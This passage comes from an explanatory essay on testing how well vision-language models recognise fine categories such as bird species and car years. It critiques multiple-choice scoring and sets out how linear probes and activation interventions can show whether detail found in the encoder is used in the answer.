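On cars, training mostly replaced generic answers with ones that named a close parent category of the true label. Only 3.8 percent of answers were exact, compared with 12.4 percent for the best of 64. Perhaps the original model could recognise many of the car models but only sometimes guessed the right year by luck. Or it may have been able to recognise the years too but left them out, since training on birds would not teach it to add a year. Asking "Which year is this car from?" many times would distinguish these explanations,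 because the answers would cluster on the right year only if the model could recognise it.

### Choosing a name from a list

Offering a list of names is another way to require a specific answer. Rayeed and colleagues asked 18 models for the common names of 100,000 organisms, once as an open question and once with four options. On average, the models answered 3.9 percent correctly without the options and 64.5 percent correctly with them. The researchers conclude that the models have the knowledge but can't retrieve it without help.

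The figures don't support so strong a conclusion. Guessing alone gets 25 percent with four options. If a model can answer some questions and guesses on the rest, a score of 64.5 percent means it can answer about 53 percent. Even those answers may not depend on recognizing the species. The wrong options came at random from the same biological class, so the alternatives to a golden-winged warbler could be a penguin, a duck and an ostrich. A model that recognized only that the bird was a small songbird would choose correctly.

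Scores on the open question probably also understate how well the models can identify species. The same models gave the right scientific name 12.3 percent of the time, three times as often as the right common name. One species can have several common names, and under a strict marking rule only the listed one counts as correct.

A list of close relatives makes a better test. *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (2026) applies a strict version to language models that answer questions without images. The test starts at the broadest level of detail and moves to finer ones. At each level, the model must give the true answer a higher probability than each of 20 wrong answers, under three different wordings. A model that ranked the 21 answers at random would pass a level about 5 percent of the time if its three rankings were always the same, and about once in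 9,000 tries if they were independent. For the warbler, the levels could be "bird", "warbler" and the species, with other warblers as the wrong answers at the finest level. The test finds the finest level at which the model prefers the true answer, but the tester still needs the probabilities of the other warblers to see how widely the model spreads its probability.

### A detail that no answer uses

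Forced answers can also fail to reveal a difference that the network represents internally. Suppose a fourth model divides its answers evenly between golden-winged and blue-winged warblers for every photograph of either species, but a linear probe on its vision encoder tells the two apart on 90 percent of new photographs. The even split looks like uncertainty about the image, yet a sharper photograph doesn't help because the encoder already separates the species. That information may not reach the language model, or the language model may not have connected it with the two names.

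*The LLM Bottleneck* (2025) reports a gap of this kind in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. It applied linear probes to the image embeddings at three points: after the vision encoder, after the connecting layer and at the last layer of the language model. On photographs of plants, the probes were more accurate than the model's own answers, by a margin that grew as the categories became finer. At the finest level, with 4,271 categories, a probe classified 65 percent of the photographs correctly.

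That result is weaker evidence of unused knowledge than it seems. The probes learned the plants' names from ten labelled photographs of each plant, so the model may have separated the plants without having names for them. The reported accuracy is also the highest each probe reached on the test photographs at any point in its training, so it is somewhat higher than the probe's accuracy would be on new photographs.

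Probes at different positions can help locate where the detail is lost. *Responses Fall Short of Understanding* (2026), a study of questions about documents, trains separate probes at every layer on the image tokens, the question tokens, all tokens together, and the last token alone. If probes can read the warbler's species from the image tokens but not from the last token, that information has probably not reached the position where the model begins its answer.

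A probe's success shows only that a difference is available to the model. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026), a study of hazard detection on building sites, therefore also intervenes on the network to test whether the model uses what the probes find. With the fourth model, the tester could record the activity that separates the two species while the model processes a photograph of one, then copy it into a run on a photograph of the other. If the forced answers stay evenly divided, the model doesn't use that activity to choose a name.

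Further questions can show whether the detail reaches the language model in another form. The golden-winged warbler in the photograph has a black throat, while a blue-winged warbler has a yellow one. The tester can ask, "Is this bird's throat black or yellow?" If the model answers correctly, it has information about the difference and lacks only the link to the species name. Adding a description of both species to the original question should then produce the right name. If the answers about the throat are no better than chance, the language model is not using the difference that the probe found in the encoder.
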